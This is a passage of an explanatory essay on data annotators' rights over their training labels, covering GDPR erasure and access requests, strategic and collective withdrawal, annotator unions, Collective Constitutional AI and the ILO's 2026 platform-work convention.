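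Even a successful request may remove a label only from the dataset and leave the trained model unchanged. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting those data back out of it. A reward model that has learned from thousands of people's choices without their names would probably pass this test, but the Sony model that keeps a separate set of weights for each annotator might not. The board says regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase data or, in serious cases, the model itself. Ruth would have to show that the training was unlawful, not merely that she regrets taking part.

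Annotators have had trouble with requests much simpler than withdrawing a label. On 27 October 2026, noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announced five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse Scale AI, among other things, of never answering the workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI says that the claims are unfounded and that workers must consent to its practices. No regulator has ruled yet. The company has no main base in the EU, so there is no single lead regulator, and the workers had to complain separately in the countries where they live.

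The complaints draw on *Surveillance at scale*, a report that the French research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published on 15 October. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes the report's findings, which come from 35 interviews and a technical analysis of the platform. The researchers identified 16 tools that recorded workers' biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform, and found that an automated system used performance and behaviour data to assign tasks. These findings concern data about the workers, not their labels, so they don't show how Outlier would treat a request to withdraw labels, but workers who can't find out what a company holds about them will struggle to say what it should delete.

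Companies also have a new reason to refuse access requests. The Court of Justice has held that even a person's first request can be "excessive" in some circumstances, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). That case involved a so-called GDPR hopper, someone who makes requests to company after company in the hope of compensation, which is very different from an annotator asking once about her own work.

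The law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They had not taken effect by the end of October 2026, according to *RGPD et IA* (Fernandez, 2026). One amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, so they wouldn't always need consent. They would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights and let people object. In the Commission's first draft, the right to object was unconditional. If that provision survived, Ruth would no longer need to explain her particular situation, and the company could no longer refuse by citing compelling reasons of its own.

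Another change in the draft would hurt the annotator by letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A vendor might accuse her of this if she wanted her records for a pay dispute, or was just curious about how her labels had affected the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* criticises the package more broadly as deregulation, often at the expense of privacy and workers' rights.

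### When only some people withdraw

The annotators who withdraw are likely to be those who object most to what the chatbot does, not a random sample, so their departure could make it worse. Suppose 40 people have judged whether the chatbot may repeat slurs, and 24 said it may not. The army contract then appals nine of the 24, who withdraw their labels. The remaining vote is 16 to 15 in favour of repeating slurs, so by leaving on principle Ruth has helped to produce a chatbot that she would like even less.

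Annotators could also withdraw labels strategically. Withdrawing a vote moves the margin by one, while switching sides moves it by two, so reversing this vote takes nine withdrawals but only five false labels. However, an annotator who withdraws doesn't have to lie and can wait until she knows how the vote went. The requester can prevent this by not revealing the count until it has trained the model.

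Withdrawals put the representation of minority groups at particular risk. In the imaginary project in *CrowdWorkSheets*, the requester chose people who had suffered online harassment because they would recognise it, and warned them that the tweets might bring back past trauma. If they withdrew more often than others, the dataset would gradually lose the knowledge it was meant to capture. The requester could give more weight to those who remain, so that if four of ten people from a group stayed, each would count two and a half times. But this would also give more weight to any peculiar views those four held. Recruiting new people from the same group is better, though slower. Either way, the requester should publish how many labels each group has withdrawn, as long as the groups are large enough that individuals can't be identified.

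The requester is more likely to worry about money. If one annotator could force a company to retrain a released chatbot at a cost of $10 million, she could demand a large sum for dropping her request, even if her labels had cost $400 and made no difference. A competitor might pay people to make such requests. A right to be left out of future training would give her much less leverage, because the company could replace her labels for about what it originally paid. Forty people who withdrew together might delay the next model by a few weeks while the vendor found replacements, but companies already face that risk from staff resignations.

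Ruth would also keep her wages, since the requester could use her labels from March to October. The requester might pay less for labels that annotators can withdraw, but it would probably lose few of them, because most annotators have little reason to go back over old work.

Retraining the chatbot for each request would also be bad for its users. Because training is partly random, a new run without Ruth's labels might change how the chatbot answers medical questions while leaving its handling of slurs the same. The company would have to repeat its safety tests, and businesses that rely on the chatbot would have to check that their products still worked.

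A better arrangement would be for the requester to delete Ruth's labels from the dataset within a month and leave them out of every model it starts training after that. If it deceived her or never paid her, it should also retire or retrain the existing model sooner than planned, unless it can show that her labels made no detectable difference. It should then tell her which models were already trained on her labels and who else has a copy.

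## Would annotators be better served by collective rights than by individual ones?

If Ruth alone withdraws her labels, the vendor can soon replace her, but all 40 people who label slurs may delay the next model by withdrawing theirs together. A union, an association or elected representatives could also receive reports about the model, raise objections and negotiate on behalf of all annotators.

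### Forty annotators instead of one

A requester needs far less computing to measure a group's effect than one person's. In the earlier example, 60% of 10,000 comparisons favoured answer A, and removing Ruth's ten votes for A changed its chance of winning by 0.04 percentage points. Suppose that retraining on identical data typically changes that chance by about one point, purely at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the requester would have to train the model with the labels, and again without them, about

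16 × (random variation / effect)²

times each. For Ruth, that is 16 × (1 / 0.04)², or 10,000 times. If all 40 people had cast ten votes for A, removing them would change the result by 1.7 points, and about six runs of each kind would be enough.

However, this measures only what the group's labels have in common. Suppose 24 of the 40 always chose A and 16 always chose B. Without any of their labels, A would still have 60% of the votes (5,760 of 9,600). A report that the group had no effect would be accurate, but the 16 would not learn how their votes for B affected the result.

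A group can also object without revealing which member complained. Most members of Kenya's Data Labelers Association keep their membership secret because they fear repercussions from the platforms, according to its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, quoted by Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. But somebody has to speak for the group, and that person takes on the risk. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, one member said she had lost her job after speaking up for others. Representatives therefore need to be protected from dismissal or employed by the association instead of the vendor.

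Confidentiality agreements can stop a group from forming. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a worker whose agreement prevented her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did, so she said she worked for a call centre. If annotators can't describe their tasks to one another, 40 people may have the same complaint about a guideline and each believe nobody else does.

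The best argument for collective rights is that some decisions can't be made separately for each person. A vendor can pay one annotator more than another, but the two can't each have their own policy on slurs in the same chatbot. Decisions about which armies or companies may use a model are similar.

Workers have occasionally negotiated over such matters. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes DataWorks, a data services firm inside an American university that hires people from groups with little access to computing careers. After workshops on how machine learning uses data, the workers drew partly on their own knowledge of racism to question an annotation project they considered harmful. They eventually renegotiated the project's design and how they would carry it out.

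DataWorks had unusual advantages. Its workers earned salaries with health insurance, the university subsidised the firm, and workers could ask clients directly about a project's goals. An annotator who is paid by the task and doesn't know the client's name would find it much harder to ask such questions.

### Coordinated labels and outvoted members

Annotators who can organise a complaint together can also coordinate their labels. For example, if the median decides and the five annotators who wanted a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all report honestly, the result is 5. If the last three form an association and agree to report 6, the reports become 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the median rises to 6.

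The members who wanted 6 and 8 have gained, but the member who wanted 5 would have done better by ignoring the agreement. With any median, as long as preferences are single-peaked, no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Moving the median up requires somebody at or below it to report a higher number, and that person ends up further from what she wants. An association can therefore steer a median only by getting at least one member to label against her own interests. With a mean, the association could gain without making any member worse off, because all the members who want a higher setting could exaggerate.

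So the association shouldn't be able to see how individual members label, for the same reason that unions hold secret ballots. It could still argue openly for a different guideline or call on its members to stop work. A strike puts pressure on the requester without deceiving it, while coordinated false labels deceive the requester and also affect users who have no part in the dispute.

Bargaining creates another problem for minorities. Suppose the vendor offers the association either a 5% pay rise or a rule against repeating slurs. If four of the 40 members belong to the group that the slurs insult, the other 36 may reasonably take the money. Reserving seats for the four on the negotiating committee would give them a hearing, but the majority could still outvote them.

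For this reason, some rights should stay with individuals even where a union is strong. Ruth should be able to see her own record, have it corrected, and decline work she finds objectionable, whatever her colleagues prefer. These rights have little effect on the other members, whereas a right to change the guideline affects everyone who has to work under it.

### What annotators ask for

Seeing or controlling the model ranks very low among the demands that data workers and their allies have published. Five lists contain 28 demands in total. The Communications Workers of America drew up seven after the 2025 survey of American data workers, and SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* gives eight that Kenyan and German workers agreed on in Nairobi. Kloiber's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* lists five. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*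 (2026) reports four aims of the Kenyan association, and AFP reports four guarantees that the association wants in a code of conduct.

| Subject | Lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Pay | 5 of 5 |
| Mental health | 5 of 5 |
| Freedom to organise or speak out | 5 of 5 |
| Clearer or more secure employment terms | 4 of 5 |
| Labels' effect on a model, or control over its behaviour | 0 of 5 |

The Nairobi group's call for contracts that state the nature of the work explicitly comes closest to a demand about the model. The lists also overlap, because the Kenyan association had a part in most of them, so they don't represent five separate workforces.

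The Data Workers' Inquiry lets data workers choose their own questions and research their own workplaces, so it is a useful check on what concerns them. Of 14 projects summarised on its website, none is about annotators' influence on a model. The subjects include drug dependency among content moderators, closed accounts, poor training, and Amazon's practice of paying some workers in gift cards. One project is about consent, but to companies collecting images of workers' bodies.

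Annotators sometimes raise the subject when an interviewer gives them the chance. One American in the 2025 study, who had labeled satellite images, said, "I would love to see the end product and know it's not something horrible." When Joan Kinyua, the Kenyan association's president, told the AI Now Institute what she would change, she mentioned disclosing the client and the purpose of the work before she mentioned pay, holidays and medical care. She thought she might have better feedback if the company discussed the technology with her.

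Both asked about the purpose of the work, not about their own influence on a model. The lists may also understate people's interest, because organisers tend to ask for what they think they can win. In the American survey, 63% of workers chose paid wellness time when asked which benefits they wanted, but that question was unlikely to reveal a wish to see the model.

Still, other concerns understandably come first. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, conducted with the association while more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs because Meta had ended a contract. Nine in ten were worried about their future, and six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. The timing probably made the answers more negative, but people who may soon be out of work have little use for a report on their past labels.

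Annotators' low pay counts against giving each of them an expensive individual right. In the American survey, the median worker earned about $435 a week. If a personal influence estimate cost $500 to produce, most annotators would presumably prefer the money. Forty people could instead share one $500 group estimate at $12.50 each, or vote to do without it and ask for higher pay.

### What groups have tried

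Early attempts to organise annotators dealt with requesters' behaviour, not with models. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review requesters on criteria such as fairness and prompt payment. Before accepting a task, a worker could see whether the requester often refused to pay. Turkopticon later grew into a workers' organisation that campaigns for better conditions on the platform.

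In 2014, researchers worked with people on Mechanical Turk to create Dynamo, a platform that helped workers turn complaints into joint campaigns. Workers could anonymously propose ideas and vote on them. One campaign sent letters to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Another produced guidelines on how academics should pay and treat the workers they hire. Academics could sign the guidelines, but nobody could make them comply.

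Milagros Miceli and colleagues held design workshops with data workers at companies in Bulgaria and Latin America to work out how to document dataset production. DiSalvo and colleagues describe the aim as building documentation around workers' practices and needs. Annotators could use such a document to learn the purpose of a task and record their objections to the instructions, which would give them evidence to bargain with as a group. But the company would still have to agree to use the document, and buyers would have to read it.

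Union contracts are narrower but enforceable. In 2024, Google Help contractors employed by Accenture won a contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. In Germany, content moderators in Essen obtained screen breaks and special glasses, according to Kinyua in *Organizing Across Borders*. German law also gives staff-elected works councils a say over technology that monitors employees.

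None of these agreements covers what a model learns. Vendors sign them, but requesters write the guidelines and decide how to use the labels. The American report therefore recommends that technology companies join negotiations alongside their subcontractors, and the Nairobi group wants workers to contract directly with the client. A requester that dislikes a vendor's union can also switch vendors, and Kanyugi says employers already have people waiting to replace those who leave. Bargaining across vendors and countries would make this harder, which is one reason the Kenyan association works with groups abroad.

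One developer has let the public, rather than annotators, choose principles for a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, producing more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. Anthropic kept the statements with broad support, including across two groups that voted differently, and rewrote them as principles for training a model.

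This experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, produced a model that did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It also showed less bias than that model on a test covering nine social categories. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's. But the method disadvantaged minorities because it excluded a statement that one group cared about deeply if the other group rejected it. On a contested question such as slurs, that could leave the decision with the company.

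The participants could not require Anthropic to use the result in a product. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to those it used for Claude 3. This gave the public some influence on a released model, but the company chose which principle to take.

| Project | What participants could see | What they could change | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkopticon | Reviews of requesters | Whom they worked for | Nobody |
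| Dynamo | One another's proposals and votes | Their joint demands | Nobody |
| Documentation with data workers | Draft documents about data production | What the documents would record | Only companies that adopted them |
| DataWorks | Clients' goals | A project's design and execution | The client, once it had agreed |
| Accenture contract | Its terms | Monitoring, notice and severance | Accenture |
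| Collective Constitutional AI | Other people's statements | Principles for an experimental model | Nobody |

### Unpaid work and token consultation

An invitation to take part can be a way of getting free labour. Mona Sloane and colleagues, who popularised the term "participation-washing" in 2020, point out that people already take part in machine learning by labelling its data, often without much pay or recognition. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as this labelling; consultation, in which designers ask for opinions but still make the decisions; and justice, which needs lasting relationships and a real share of power.

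Annotators have reason to worry about more unpaid work. In the 2025 American survey, 26% said they weren't paid for training, and 53% said they weren't paid for taking the tests that qualify them for jobs. Female respondents to the Kenyan survey did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. An unpaid evening meeting about guidelines would add to this, and mostly people with spare time would attend. Paying attendees would remedy this cheaply. At $15 an hour, a three-hour meeting of 40 people would cost $1,800.

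Running an association also takes unpaid work. Arets reports that four months after the Kenyan association launched, its founders had paid all its costs themselves. Kinyua writes that the founders had underestimated how much funding and organising they would need after the launch. A requester could contribute money, but the association would then depend on a company it might have to oppose. Membership fees avoid that problem, but many annotators can barely afford them.

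Token consultation is harder to prevent than unpaid work. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned in 2022 that powerful organisations can take over participatory projects for their own ends. For example, a company might choose its policy on slurs, then hold a meeting with annotators and credit the policy to them. This would be responsibility laundering in Coyne's sense.

One reply is that consultation can improve a decision even when annotators have no power over it, because they may describe cases the policy team has overlooked. This is a good defence as long as the company describes the consultation as research and doesn't claim that the participants approved the result.

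A company that wants to offer more could say beforehand which decisions are open to annotators as a group, and promise either to adopt their choice or to explain publicly within a month why it refused. The company would keep the final say, but it couldn't quietly ignore an answer it disliked.

Participants have more bargaining power when they control something a company needs. Birhane and colleagues discuss Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster whose community recorded and labeled speech to build language technology. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings, so it could refuse outside companies that wanted them. Most annotators hand over their labels as they make them, so they can withhold only future labels.

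### The ILO's 2026 convention

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both online work and in-person work such as deliveries, and applies to self-employed workers as well as employees. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*).

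Countries that ratify the new ILO convention on platform work must take measures to realise platform workers' freedom of association and right to collective bargaining. This could help freelance annotators in particular. In the United States, for example, the main federal law protecting union organising excludes independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the workers in the 2025 survey. But Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* reports that the US government voted against the convention. It is therefore unlikely to help Ruth soon.

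The convention also requires platforms to tell workers' representatives about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or generate decisions about it, and how far those systems affect working conditions or access to work. An association could use this right to ask about software that scores annotators by how often they agree with the majority. It couldn't ask how annotators' labels affected a chatbot, unless the platform also used the chatbot to manage its workers. That might happen if a requester trained an AI judge on annotators' labels and then used it to grade them.

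De Stefano argues that the convention's requirement of "responsible use" means governments must promote bargaining over how automated systems shape pay, work intensity and discipline. This duty isn't explicit in the text, and De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so employers will probably prefer a narrower reading. In 2025, negotiators considered a proposal to give workers and their representatives access to source code, but the final text doesn't include that right. It also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which a requester could cite to withhold its guidelines from a union.

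The convention will bind only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. Governments may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise. The conference ran out of time to adopt a companion text with detailed guidance. That text would have been the natural place to specify what representatives can ask for.

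Even good information rights may go unused. Spain requires employers to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect workers, but Bot Populi reports that Spanish unions and labour inspectors lack the expertise to make full use of the law. An association that won the right to a group impact report would likewise need someone who knew to ask which validation set the requester had used and who wrote that set.
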